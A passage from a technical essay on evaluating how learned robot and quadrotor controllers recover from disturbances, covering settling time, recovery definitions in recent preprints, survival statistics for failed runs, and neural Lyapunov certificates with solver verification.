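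That gain depends on knowing where failures cluster. If there is a second cluster elsewhere, a search confined to the first will miss it and the estimate will be too low, so some samples must still be drawn from the whole distribution. Even then, a search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist.

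## How long recovery takes

A success rate measures how often a robot recovers (in some tests, before a deadline), but not how long recovery takes. If a policy holds a fixed target, experimenters can measure that time using the classical settling time unchanged. If a robot is walking or assembling parts, they first have to define recovery, and the definitions in recent preprints differ widely.

### Holding a fixed target

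Policies for quadrotors, drones with four rotors, often have to fly to a point and hover there, so engineers can read their step response as they would the pole's. *Reinforcement Learning Position Control of a Quadrotor Using Soft Actor-Critic (SAC)* (2025) describes a policy that commands the drone's thrust vector. In one flight, the drone flew 0.95 metres to its target and settled in two seconds, with no overshoot and no steady-state error on any axis. A single flight doesn't show how much the settling time varies between starting points.

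A shorter settling time isn't always better. Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control*, a preprint, wanted to be able to choose it. They trained three policies for a simulated Crazyflie, a small research quadrotor: a baseline, a faster "acrobatic" policy and a slower one for inspecting infrastructure. All three were meant to be critically damped, which in the pole's equation means ζ = 1, the fastest return without overshoot. In the baseline and acrobatic policies, the reward for horizontal position had the form

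0.6 exp(−a d²) + 0.4 exp(−20 d²)

where d is the distance from the target in metres. The baseline uses a = 0.5, so a drone hovering one metre away still earns 36 per cent of the full position reward. With a = 4, the acrobatic setting, it earns 1 per cent and loses much more by arriving late. The second term rewards closing the last few centimetres.

Lagos Suarez and colleagues also ended a training run whenever the drone exceeded 1 metre per second for the acrobatic policy or 0.2 for the inspection policy. A 0.95-metre flight takes nearly five seconds at 0.2 metres per second, so the inspection policy's settling time is long by design.

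Over 100 trials, the steady-state error was about 2 per cent, as large as the usual tolerance band. A drone with this error settles normally if the band is centred on its final position, but if the band is centred on the target, the drone could hover at the edge and drift in and out.

Comparisons between learned and classical controllers are harder to interpret. Lagos Suarez and colleagues cite an earlier study of fast trajectory tracking in which a learned controller had a better transient response, while a geometric controller, derived from the equations of rigid-body motion, had a slightly smaller steady-state error. However, *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025), which tests a quadrotor with a fixed arm whose tip has to follow a fast path, found that earlier comparisons often favoured the learned controller. The two controllers had unequal access to the objective, to representative data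 for tuning and to information about the path ahead, and any one of these differences can reverse or distort a result. When the target is fixed, there is no path ahead, so only the first two differences matter.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Prediction of PID Controller Gains for Quadrotor UAVs* (Sönmez, Montecchio and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem with its baseline. The researchers trained a policy to adjust the gains of a PID controller, a standard design that responds to the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. In simulation and in flight, the drone's orientation errors were smaller than with hand-tuned gains. Part of that improvement may come from better tuning rather than from adjusting the gains during flight. Comparing the policy with fixed gains tuned by an optimiser on the same data would separate the two effects.

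Settling time is measured relative to the final value, not the target, so a machine can settle quickly with a large error. For *Benchmarking Robot Force Control Capabilities*, a 2016 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Falco, Marvel and colleagues had two commercial robot arms press against a surface with a commanded force, 32 times for each condition. They measured the force with a separate load cell because a robot's own sensor could share its controller's errors. With a command of 50 newtons in one horizontal direction, Robot 1 settled in 0.91 seconds and Robot 2 in 0.98, and both overshot by about 0.3 newtons. But Robot 1 ended 1.8 newtons from the commanded force, while Robot 2 ended 20.6 newtons from it. Falco and colleagues had not optimised either arm and present the figures only to illustrate the method.

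### What counts as a recovery

Three preprints show the range of definitions in use. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, timed how long a simulated walking humanoid takes to recover from a push. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P-BFM*, tested a humanoid policy that reproduces recorded human movements on uneven ground, which it senses with a depth camera. Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs*, defined a recovery time for vision-language-action models, large policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Their simulated robot arm does assembly work, such as plugging in a connector. The paper reports no recovery times and marks two of its figures as "illustrative pending verification", so only its definition is useful here.

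| Preprint | Signal | Tolerance band | Entry rule | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Errors in velocity and tilt | Fixed thresholds, values not stated | Errors return below the thresholds | Receive a fixed penalty time |
| Wang and colleagues | Errors in heading and horizontal velocity | Under 30°, at most 0.5 m/s | Enter within 3 or 5 s of the push and stay until the run ends | Count as not recovered |
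| Singh and colleagues | The action the policy predicts | Within 1.5 standard deviations of the unperturbed run at the same phase of the task | First entry | Left out if failure comes within 0.5 s |

The choice of signal can change which policy seems to recover faster. After one sideways push in tests by Lee and colleagues, a robot running a baseline policy regained its walking speed, but the robot's body kept rocking by 10 to 15 degrees for almost two seconds, which timing the speed alone would have missed. Wang and colleagues don't time tilt or posture, and they warn that their rate doesn't measure recovery from falls. If the recorded human is standing still, a robot lying on its side could meet both conditions as long as it faces the right way.

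Judging recovery by a policy's actions is riskier than judging it by the system's state. Under the definition by Singh and colleagues, a policy that blindly replayed its usual actions would have a recovery time of zero even if the plug missed the socket, while a policy that found a different but successful route might never count as recovered. Timing recovery by first entry makes this worse, as the pole on a cart shows. The pole is released from rest at a small lean, with a frictionless hinge and the earlier gains, k₁ = 17 and k₂ = 4. The controller's command first passes through zero, its usual value for an upright pole, after 0.32 seconds, as it switches from pushing the pole back to slowing it down. The pole still has 51 per cent of its original lean at that moment.

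Wang and colleagues avoid this by requiring the errors to stay in the band. Each of their runs lasts 10 seconds, and a push of 50 to 200 newtons ends at 2.2 seconds. The robot has five seconds after the push to recover, so its errors must be in the band throughout the last 2.8 seconds, whatever they were before. The additional condition that they stay there for at least one second never makes a difference. If the robot recovers from the push at three seconds but its errors leave the band during a difficult dance step at eight, the run counts as a failure.

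The differences between policies depend on the deadline for recovery. In a test set balanced across six kinds of movement, the full P-BFM policy recovered in 57 per cent of runs within three seconds and in 70 per cent within five. Wang and colleagues also tested one version without explicit heading instructions and another without explicit velocity instructions. Their recovery rates were 1.9 percentage points apart at three seconds, at 35.2 and 37.0 per cent. At five seconds the gap was 6.9 points, with the version without velocity instructions ahead at 52.3 per cent.

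The push did not cause all of these failures. In 20 per cent of runs, the full policy had already left the tolerance band in the second before the push. An earlier policy called PMT had done so in 99 per cent, so, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, its five-second recovery rate of 1.1 per cent mostly reflects poor tracking before the push. Their rate also counts a run as recovered if the push never moved the robot out of the band, so it combines resistance to the push, recovery from it and ordinary tracking. Running the same movements without a push would show how many of the failures the push caused.

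### The band and the size of the push

A fixed band makes recovery time grow with the push, even when the system responds to every push in the same way. Suppose the error decays as e(t) = e₀ exp(−λt), as it does in a simple linear system. It falls to the edge ε of the band after

T = (1/λ) ln(e₀/ε)

With λ = 2 per second and ε = 0.1, the same controller takes 1.15 seconds to bring an initial error of 1 into the band and 1.50 seconds for an initial error of 2. Doubling the initial error or halving the band adds 0.35 seconds without any change in the controller. An initial error below 0.1 has a recovery time of zero.

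Setting the band as a percentage of the initial error removes the effect, because the error in this system always takes 1.96 seconds to fall to 2 per cent of its starting value. But an engineer may still need an absolute band. For example, a robot carrying a tray has to be level to within a fixed number of degrees, however hard it was pushed. For a walking robot, the band also has to be wider than the normal sway of its gait, or the robot would move outside it even when undisturbed.

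When recovery time is plotted against ln e₀, the points for the linear system lie on a straight line with slope 1/λ. If the line bends upwards for large pushes, recovery is taking longer than the extra distance to the band accounts for, as happens near the edge of a basin of attraction. An average over many pushes doesn't show how recovery time depends on e₀.

### Faster recovery or fewer falls?

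Lee and colleagues used identical pushes for every policy, which makes their comparison a good test of what a recovery time can show. One policy was trained with adversarial dynamics priors (ADP), in which a second network, the discriminator, scores how closely the robot's motion resembles a set of reference motions, and the policy earns a reward for a high score. ADP scores the motion of the centre of mass, angular momentum, contact forces and the timing of footsteps. The strongest baseline, AMP, uses the same approach with joint angles, joint speeds and the positions of hands and feet. Both policies used the same reference trajectories, which came from an optimiser with a simplified model of the robot, so the comparison isolates the choice of features.

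Lee and colleagues gave the body of a simulated Unitree G1 robot an instantaneous change in velocity forwards, backwards or to either side. The success rates and recovery times below are for a change of 3 metres per second, an impulse of 99 newton-seconds. The 80 per cent impulse threshold is based on the success rate averaged over the four directions.

| Policy | Success rate | 80% impulse threshold | Mean recovery time |
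|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 5.5% | 49.5 N s | 10.52 s |
| ADP's features, no discriminator | 14.1% | 66.0 N s | 9.73 s |
| AMP | 73.4% | 99.0 N s | 4.76 s |
| ADP | 91.4% | 115.5 N s | 2.48 s |

ADP's impulse threshold is 16.7 per cent higher than AMP's, but the difference is only one test step, from 3.0 to 3.5 metres per second. Lee and colleagues raised the velocity by 0.5 metres per second at a time, which is 16.5 newton-seconds for the 33-kilogram robot their figures imply. Each policy's true threshold lies between the last step it passed and the next one, so ADP's advantage could be anywhere from close to zero to a third.

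AMP's row also contradicts the definition, because a success rate of 73.4 per cent at 99 newton-seconds should put its threshold below 99. Every success rate in the preprint matches a whole number of successes out of 128, which suggests 32 pushes in each direction. The preprint does not make clear whether the threshold came from the same runs or from a separate set of 128. If the runs were separate, chance could easily explain one result just above 80 per cent and another at 73.4. If they were the same, AMP's threshold would be 82.5 newton-seconds at most, and ADP's lead would be at least 40 per cent.

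The other headline result is that ADP cut average recovery time by 47.9 per cent, from AMP's 4.76 seconds to 2.48. These averages include a fixed penalty for each fall. Lee and colleagues do not state the penalty, but the policy trained on the task reward alone fell in 94.5 per cent of runs and averaged 10.52 seconds, which puts the penalty between about 10.5 and 11.1 seconds. If it is 11 seconds, and every robot that stayed up also recovered, runs without a fall averaged 1.7 seconds for ADP and 2.5 for AMP. On those assumptions, ADP is about a third faster when it stays up, and roughly two thirds of the gap between the published averages comes from ADP falling less often.

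When Lee and colleagues removed angular momentum from ADP's features, the mean recovery time rose from 2.48 to 6.74 seconds and the success rate fell to 45.3 per cent. The same calculation implies an average of about 1.6 seconds for runs without a fall, much the same as before the removal. Angular momentum appears to help the robot stay up, but there is little evidence that it speeds up the recoveries that succeed.

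Even among runs without falls, the difference in recovery time partly reflects how close the push is to each policy's limit. A push of 99 newton-seconds is close to AMP's limit but further below ADP's, and recoveries tend to be slow near the limit. Repeating the test with a gentler push that both policies nearly always survive would show whether ADP still recovers faster. Lee and colleagues demonstrated ADP on a physical G1 that they pushed by hand, but did not measure its recovery time.

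### Runs with no recovery time

Leaving falls out of the average recovery time avoids an arbitrary penalty but creates a worse problem, because it can favor a policy that falls more often. Suppose policy A recovers from 9 of 10 pushes in 2 seconds on average, policy B recovers from 5 of 10 in 1 second on average, and the robot falls in all other runs. B looks twice as fast, but that may be only because it falls after the hard pushes, from which A recovers slowly.

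A capped mean includes every run. The experimenter chooses a cap c and records c for any run that has not recovered by then, including falls. With a cap of 5 seconds, the averages are

A: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3 s

B: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.0 s

so A is now ahead. This measure is closely related to finite-time basin stability b(t), the probability of returning within time t. The capped mean equals the area under the curve of runs that have not yet recovered:

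m(c) = ∫₀ᶜ (1 − b(t)) dt

The cap determines how heavily a fall counts relative to a slow recovery, and here the ranking changes at a cap of 3.25 seconds. With a cap of 3 seconds, B is slightly ahead, averaging 2.0 seconds against 2.1. The experimenter needs a reason for the cap, such as the time before the robot's next task begins, and should choose it before seeing the results. The experimenter should also report the success rate and the full curve b(t) with the average, since they do not depend on the cap.

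#### Censored runs

Some runs end for reasons unrelated to the robot's balance. If a camera fails 1.5 seconds after a push, the experimenter knows only that recovery would have taken longer than that. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Discarding it wastes information, and counting it as a failure makes the policy look worse than it is.

A Kaplan–Meier curve uses the part of the run that the experimenter did observe. At each time tᵢ when one or more robots recover, let rᵢ be the number that recover and nᵢ the number of runs still under observation and unrecovered just before. The estimated share not yet recovered at time t is

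S(t) = Π (1 − rᵢ/nᵢ)

with the product taken over all recovery times up to t. Suppose that of ten robots, three recover after 1 second. The camera then fails in two runs at 1.5 seconds, three more robots recover after 2 seconds, and the last two are still stumbling when observation stops at 5 seconds. After 1 second, S is 0.7. Only five unrecovered robots remain under observation just before 2 seconds, so S then falls to 0.7 × (1 − 3/5) = 0.28. The estimated recovery rate by 2 seconds is 72 per cent. It would be 60 per cent if the two lost runs counted as failures and 75 per cent if the experimenter dropped them.

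This estimate assumes that the censored runs would have continued much like those still under observation. The assumption holds when a camera fails at random, but not when an operator catches a robot because it looks about to fall, since the runs that end early are then the ones most likely to fail.

#### Falls as competing outcomes

A fall, unlike a camera failure, is a competing outcome, because a robot that has fallen can no longer make the recovery being timed. Treating the fall as censored means assuming that the robot would have recovered at the same rate as those still standing.

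The error can be large. Suppose all the falls in the example of A and B happen in the first half second. If the experimenter treats them as censored, B has five runs left just before 1 second, and all five recover. Its Kaplan–Meier curve shows every run recovered by 1 second, although half ended in a fall. A's curve also shows complete recovery, but not until 2 seconds, so B again looks better.

Singh and colleagues make the mistake of leaving early failures out of their median recovery time. They censor a run if the task fails within half a second of the disturbance, and they take the median from uncensored runs only. A policy that immediately dropped the part in half its runs could have the same median recovery time as one that never dropped it. They also censor runs in which a classifier has low confidence about the phase of the task, and such runs are probably most common after the worst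 disturbances.

A cumulative incidence curve handles falls correctly. It estimates the share of all runs that have recovered by time t:

I(t) = Σ U(tᵢ) × rᵢ/nᵢ

where the sum covers recovery times up to t, U(tᵢ) is the estimated share of runs that had neither recovered nor fallen just before tᵢ, and nᵢ counts the runs still under observation in that condition. For B, U is 0.5 just before 1 second, and all five remaining robots recover, so I is 0.5 × 5/5 = 0.5, as it should be. A second curve for falls completes the picture. Camera failures can still count as censored in both curves. If there are none, I(t) is simply the number of recoveries by time t divided by the number of runs.

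### Errors in runs of different lengths

Failures also distort averages of error over time, even when nobody calculates a recovery time. Li, Murtadha and colleagues encountered this problem in a simulated tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields (*From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, a 2026 preprint from the company Sapient Intelligence). Every half millisecond, the controller sets the voltages of 12 magnetic coils to keep the plasma's shape, position and current at their targets. A run lasts up to 100 steps but ends immediately if, for example, the plasma touches the wall.

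Li and colleagues compared two controllers over 15 runs. One is a reconstruction of the classical design used on MAST-U, a British tokamak. The other came from Praxist, their system of AI agents that build and test designs over many rounds. Neither is a neural network, and both received the simulator's true values for the quantities they were controlling, so this comparison is not direct evidence about learned policies. A third set of runs had no feedback. The error in the table is the 95th percentile of tracking error over all steps, so 5 per cent of steps had larger errors.

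| Controller | Steps survived, of 1,500 | Runs completed, of 15 | Error, all steps | Error, common steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 1,039 | 4 | 4.89 | 4.89 |
| Classical design | 1,222 | 11 | 4.42 | 2.99 |
| Praxist design | 1,264 | 10 | 4.65 | 2.86 |

Over all steps, feedback seems to reduce the error by only 5 to 10 per cent, although the plasma is unstable without it. This is because a controller that holds the plasma longer adds more steps from late in the run, when the plasma is often close to failure and errors are large, while one that loses the plasma early adds none of these. Li and colleagues therefore cut each run at the point where a run from the same start had failed without feedback, then recalculated the error. Over these common steps, both controllers reduce the error by about 40 per cent, and the Praxist design moves slightly ahead of the classical one.

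Measuring error on only the common steps can also mislead, because it leaves out everything that happens later. In the one scenario without perturbations, the two controllers had almost equal errors on the common steps, 2.76 for the classical design and 2.81 for Praxist's. Over the full runs, the errors were 13.46 and 3.76 respectively. The classical controller's tracking had deteriorated badly late in those runs, after the common steps ended.

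## Proving that a neural controller returns

Experiments with disturbances leave most of a machine's states untested. A Lyapunov function V, the energy-like function introduced with the pole on a cart, can help prove that the machine recovers from every state in a region. In neural Lyapunov control, researchers train V as a neural network together with the controller, then use a solver to prove that V falls throughout the region. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the machine, and so far these models are small.

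### From a Lyapunov function to part of the basin

Let H be the set of states where V falls. H may include states outside the basin of attraction, because a trajectory that starts in H can leave it while V is falling, and V may then rise again.

The certified region is therefore a level set Ω_c, the bounded region V ≤ c described earlier, chosen to lie inside H. A trajectory that starts in it can't leave, because leaving would require V to rise above c. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos write the best available level as

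c_max = sup{ c > 0 : V̇(x) < 0 for every x ≠ 0 in Ω_c }

A digital controller acts in steps, so the condition becomes V(xₜ₊₁) < V(xₜ), and the state could jump over the edge of the region in one step. In the preprint *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) prove the decrease inside a box, then enlarge the box by the farthest the state can move in one step. They set c just below the lowest value of V in the strip between the two boxes. A state in the inner box with V below c cannot jump out, because it would land in the strip, where V is above c, but each step from the inner box must lower V.

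A level set gives only an inner estimate of the basin, and a small linear system shows how much its size depends on V:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 4x₂,  ẋ₂ = −x₂

Every solution returns to zero, so the basin is the whole plane. The function V = x₁² + 5x₂² certifies this because it falls along solutions everywhere except at the target. But V = x₁² + x₂² certifies nothing, because it rises wherever x₁ = x₂, at any distance from the target. A failed search for a certificate is therefore weak evidence that a controller is unstable.

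The difference between H and a level set is easy to overlook. The preprint *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height. A plot shows that V falls over an area larger than any level set that fits in the target domain, and the preprint presents this as a sign that the basin is larger than the guaranteed region. The basin probably is larger, but the plot doesn't prove it, because a trajectory that starts in H but outside the level set could leave H.

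### Training the controller and V together

For linear systems, engineers can find a Lyapunov function V by solving an algebraic equation, and for polynomial systems they can use convex optimisation. Neither method covers neural controllers in general. *Hybrid Systems Neural Control with Region-of-Attraction Planner* (Meng and Fan, 2023) lists Richards and colleagues (2018) and Chang and colleagues (2019) among the researchers who used neural networks instead. Chang and colleagues used a solver to find states that violate the Lyapunov conditions and added these counterexamples to the training data.

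That loop is still the core of the method, but the original version had a flaw. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the controller's command at the target did not hold the system still, so the target was not an equilibrium and the convergence guarantee was unsound.

Wang, Andersson and Tron (2024), in *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search*, used the solver at each training step to find the worst violation in the region, then adjusted both networks by gradient descent to reduce it. They also enlarged the certified region by maximising the size of a square that fits inside the level set. Their systems had two to four state variables.

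Ledesma Martin and Pauli's procedure shows the current form of the loop. The controller first learns to copy a linear-quadratic regulator, the classical design for a linear model, because training both networks from random starting values often fails. V then trains alone with this controller held fixed. Finally both train together on the loss

max{ 0, V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x) + δ }

where π is the controller, f gives the next state and δ ≥ 0 is a safety margin. The loss is zero wherever V falls by at least δ. Every ten passes, a search starts from random states and follows the gradient towards the largest violation. Training continues with the violating states added to the data, and then a solver checks the whole region. If the solver finds a counterexample, it joins the data and another round begins.

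Their best network, V(x) = ½|G(x) − G(0)|², is positive by design, so the solver only has to check that it decreases. Here G is a network that changes the distance between any two states by a factor between μ and ν. On a pendulum, the solver verified this design in the first round in all five runs, while a plain network needed 5.4 rounds on average.

Counterexamples can repair a controller that nearly works, but they are a poor way to find one. Li and colleagues therefore added an earlier training stage based on a theorem by Zubov. For a trajectory φ(t, x) that starts at x, define

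W(x) = tanh( a ∫₀^∞ |φ(t, x)|ᵖ dt )

with positive constants a and p. The integral adds up the distance from the target over time. It stays finite if the trajectory returns fast enough, which makes W less than one, and outside the basin W equals one. The set where W is below one is therefore the entire basin, not just an inner part. Li and colleagues train V to approximate W, draw training states from both sides of the current boundary, and enlarge the training region when returning trajectories travel beyond it. Random sampling would be inefficient, since the final certified region for a cart and pole fills less than 1 per cent of the training region.

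The cart and pole needed both stages, which together produced a verified controller in all five runs. Every run with counterexamples alone failed even a test on simulated trajectories. With the Zubov stage alone, all the simulated trajectories returned in every run, but a gradient search always found states where V did not decrease. So a controller can pass a simulation test even when its V does not prove that the system will return.

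### How a solver checks every state

A solver has to prove an inequality at infinitely many states. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial by the same group, set up the problem for a box B of states and a next-state function g. At every x in B, one of two things must hold: either V(x) ≥ ρ, so that x is outside the region to be certified, or

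V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in B

where κ is the fraction by which V must fall at each step.

The verifier, α,β-CROWN, bounds each nonlinear operation above and below with straight lines. For example, the common network operation max(0, z) lies below the line (z + 1)/2 when z is between −1 and 1. At z = 0 the line is too high by 0.5. Splitting the interval at zero removes this error, because the operation is exactly 0 on one half and exactly z on the other. The verifier combines these bounds through the controller, the model and V to bound the worst possible change in V over a box. If the result is too loose to prove the condition, the verifier cuts the box in two and bounds each half. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

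These proofs also become slow as the number of boxes grows. Cutting every axis into eight pieces gives 64 boxes for two state variables and about 69 billion for twelve. A good verifier cuts only where necessary, but it may still run out of time without finding a proof or a counterexample.

Training can make networks easier to verify. The verifier's bounds are differentiable, so they can serve directly as a training loss. In the tutorial's example of a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, networks trained this way were five times faster to verify than networks trained on counterexamples.

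States very close to the target need separate treatment because both V and its rate of change approach zero there, so small numerical errors can obscure their signs. Ledesma Martin and Pauli exclude a small neighbourhood, so their proof doesn't establish convergence to the target itself. Li and colleagues instead exclude a small level set, which a trajectory can't leave once it enters. The iron-ball preprint proves convergence near the target using the linearised equations, whose errors all decay there, and uses a solver for the rest of the region.

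### How large the certified regions are

The table gives average results over five training runs. The sizes are the volumes of certified regions for the three smallest systems, and of regions with weaker support for the other two.

| Work | System and number of state variables | Evidence | Size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Pendulum, 2 | Proof | 821 | Within 4.3 minutes, including training |
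| Li and colleagues (2025) | Pendulum with a strong motor, 2 | Proof | 2,947 | 3.6 seconds |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Cart and pole, 4 | Proof | 306 | 21 hours |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Quadrotor in a plane, 6 | Gradient search found no violation | 6.6 million | – |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Quadrotor in three dimensions, 12 | Over a million simulated runs returned | 1.2 billion | – |

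Volumes can't be compared across different numbers of dimensions. A twelve-dimensional cube with a volume of 1.2 billion has sides of length only 5.7, while a square with an area of 2,947 has sides of length 54.

For the six-variable quadrotor, Li and colleagues proved that trajectories can't leave a smaller level set, V ≤ 0.2. The proof took 58 hours and doesn't show that the trajectories reach the target. For the twelve-variable quadrotor, a longer gradient search often still found states where V didn't decrease.

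Li and colleagues' verifier is a real advance in speed on small systems. It took three to four seconds on each two-variable system, while dReal, the solver common in earlier work, took between two minutes and eleven hours. The gains in certified volume are harder to interpret. The certified region for the cart and pole was over 300 times larger than the best earlier method's, but that method succeeded in only one run in five. The earlier methods also used discrete-time models and fixed training boxes, which can limit the size of the region they certify.

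The size of the basin also depends on the machine. The motor on Ledesma Martin and Pauli's pendulum can exert 6 newton-metres, while gravity exerts at most 0.74. The motor can therefore lift the pendulum from any angle, unlike the cart limited to half of gravity in the earlier example, so we should expect a large basin.

A neural V isn't always better than a simple one. On the pendulum, Ledesma Martin and Pauli's best network certified 2.5 times the area that a quadratic function did. But when a vehicle had to follow a circular path, the quadratic function certified 2.3 times the area of the best network, in less than half the time.

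### A bound on settling time

A Lyapunov function can also limit the settling time, provided that the proof includes how fast V falls. Suppose that throughout the certified region

c₁|x|² ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂|x|² and V̇(x) ≤ −2aV(x)

The condition on V̇ gives V(x(t)) ≤ V(x₀)e^(−2at) for a start at x₀. Combining this with the two bounds on V gives

c₁|x(t)|² ≤ c₂|x₀|²e^(−2at)

and therefore

|x(t)| ≤ √(c₂/c₁) |x₀| e^(−at)

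The right-hand side falls to the edge ε of the tolerance band at

T = (1/a) ln( √(c₂/c₁) |x₀| / ε )

With a = 1 per second, c₂/c₁ = 4, |x₀| = 1 and ε = 0.02, T is ln 100, or about 4.6 seconds. The bound keeps falling after T, so the error can't leave the band again. T is therefore an upper limit on the settling time, not just on the time of first entry.

Pure exponential decay at the same rate would take 3.9 seconds. The extra 0.7 seconds allows for the error to grow to as much as twice its initial size before it shrinks. If V has elongated level sets, it can fall even while the error grows.

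The bound can be much longer than the true settling time if V is a poor choice. For the linear system above, the slowest start at a distance of one takes 7.3 seconds to settle. Choosing V = x₁² + 5x₂² gives a = 0.106 and a bound of 45 seconds. Choosing V = x₁² + 144x₂² gives a = 0.833 and a bound of 7.7 seconds, even though c₂/c₁ is much larger.

For a controller that acts in steps, the fraction κ replaces a, and the bound becomes

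N = 2 ln( √(c₂/c₁) |x₀| / ε ) / (−ln(1 − κ))

steps. With κ = 0.1 and the other numbers unchanged, this is 88 steps, or 4.4 seconds at 20 steps per second.

In Ledesma Martin and Pauli's networks, c₂/c₁ equals (ν/μ)² by construction. When they raised this ratio from 4 to 1,024 on the pendulum, with one training run per setting, the certified area fell from 1,511 to 232. At the same decay rate, the larger ratio would also lengthen the settling-time bound, from 4.6 to 7.4 seconds with a = 1. Rounder level sets may therefore improve both measures. However, their solver checks only that V falls, not that it does so at a stated rate, so their proofs don't yet supply the a or κ that the formulas need.

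### Learned estimates of the basin

A hybrid system switches between several sets of equations, called modes. For example, a car handles differently when it drives from asphalt onto ice, and a walking robot's joint speeds jump when a foot lands. A hybrid system can be unstable even if every mode is stable, because it may switch before the error has time to shrink.

Meng and Fan's planner tries to make each switch land in the basin of the next mode. They first train a controller and a V for each mode. They then simulate 1,000 to 10,000 starts for each configuration, such as a target speed and position, to estimate the largest level c of V below which starts return. Another network learns to predict c from the configuration. Before a switch, the planner adjusts the current configuration until the predicted entry state has a V below the next mode's estimated level. In one simulation, the car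 slowed and steered slightly left before an icy turn, while cars under the other controllers left the road.

This estimate can be too large or too small. A certified level set may be much smaller than the basin, but for the model used in the proof it never extends outside it. Meng and Fan's network minimises squared error, which penalises overestimating the level no more than underestimating it. As with any sampled estimate of a basin, failures can also lie between the simulated starting states.

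Meng and Fan prove a stability theorem, but it requires constants for V and for the jump between modes in each configuration. Since these take too long to compute, the planner uses fixed safety margins, such as aiming for 90 per cent of the estimated level. They acknowledge that imperfectly trained networks may not perform as the theory predicts. In exchange, the method works on systems too complex for most solvers, including a nine-variable car, and runs 10 to 50 times faster than a controller that optimises its future actions at every step.

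### What the proofs leave out

#### Size

Estimates differ on how large a system exact proofs can handle. The preprint *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) gives a limit of six to twelve state variables for neural Lyapunov methods. In the 2025 experiments by Li and colleagues, the largest system with a full proof had four. Part of the difference may come from the type of model. A continuous-time proof multiplies the gradient of V by the equations of motion, and Li and colleagues attribute their difficulty with larger systems to loose bounds on these products. Both limits are far below the 58 state variables needed for the joint positions and speeds of a G1 humanoid.

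A proof about a larger system may also establish less. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) verifies, for a ten-variable quadrotor, a region in which neighbouring trajectories converge. In simulation, some trajectories leave this region and later return, but the proof doesn't cover them while they are outside.

Sampling scales much better. For a quadrotor in changing wind, *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) reports that the controller reached the target from all one million random starts. With no failures, the rule of three gives a failure rate below about three in a million at 95 per cent confidence, for starts drawn the same way.

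In the preprint *SCORE*, Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026) instead estimate the worst value of V̇ from samples. They run many simulated searches that move towards states where V̇ is high, then fit a distribution with a finite upper limit to the highest values from separate batches. If the upper confidence bound on that limit is below zero, they accept the region. They applied this to a system with 500 state variables at a nominal confidence of 99.99 per cent. That figure assumes that the searches explored the region well enough, which a finite number of samples can't generally confirm.

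#### Contacts and cameras

Contacts make a proof difficult because V can jump upwards when a foot lands. The proof has to cover the motion between contacts, the jump itself and every time the jump could occur. Meng and Fan use sampling to avoid this last requirement.

For a policy that uses a camera, a proof about the whole loop needs a function that gives the camera image for every state of the machine. That function would have to include the lighting, the background and anything that blocks the view. Finding such a function is a bigger obstacle than the vision network, since α,β-CROWN already supports the convolutions in such networks.

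#### The model and the machine

Even a complete proof holds only for the equations given to the solver. Ledesma Martin and Pauli approximate the pendulum's motion in steps of 0.05 seconds, so their proof concerns the approximation. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces the equations of a quadrotor with a small neural network trained to imitate them. A proof about the network applies to the quadrotor only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

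Robust certificates address this objection by including a bounded error w in the model. The tutorial by Li and colleagues requires that

V(g(x, w)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w)

where ψ(w) limits how much the error can raise V in one step. If ψ(w) never exceeds s, and s ≤ κρ, a state with V ≤ ρ stays in that level set. The guarantee is weaker, since a persistent error can keep the state away from the target. Li, Swensen and Hosseinzadeh (2025), in *Provably-Stable Neural Network-Based Control of Nonlinear Systems*, likewise prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the target when they bound the error of a linear approximation.

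The certified region also shrinks. Consider

ẋ = −x + x³ + d, with |d| ≤ 0.2

Without d, the basin is the interval from −1 to 1. With V = x² and the worst possible d, V falls only where |x| − |x|³ > 0.2, so the certified interval shrinks to ±0.88 and the state is guaranteed only to come within 0.21 of the target. Once the bound on d exceeds 0.385, no interval can be certified. The 12 per cent loss compounds with dimension, so the certified volume is 46 per cent of the original for six independent copies of this equation and 21 per cent for twelve.

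The usefulness of a robust certificate depends on how large an error it allows. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) includes wind in its six-variable quadrotor model, but the wind changes the horizontal acceleration by at most 0.003 metres per second squared, about 0.03 per cent of gravity.

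## How fast small errors grow

Lyapunov proofs cover only machines with small models. Anyone with a simulator can run a weaker test on a policy of any size by starting two rollouts from almost the same state and checking whether the gap between them shrinks or grows. The average growth rate of that gap is the Lyapunov exponent.

### Estimating the exponent

Let d₀ be the initial gap between the two states and dₜ the gap after t steps. If the gap changes exponentially, then dₜ ≈ d₀e^(λt), and the rate is

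λ = (1/t) ln(dₜ/d₀)

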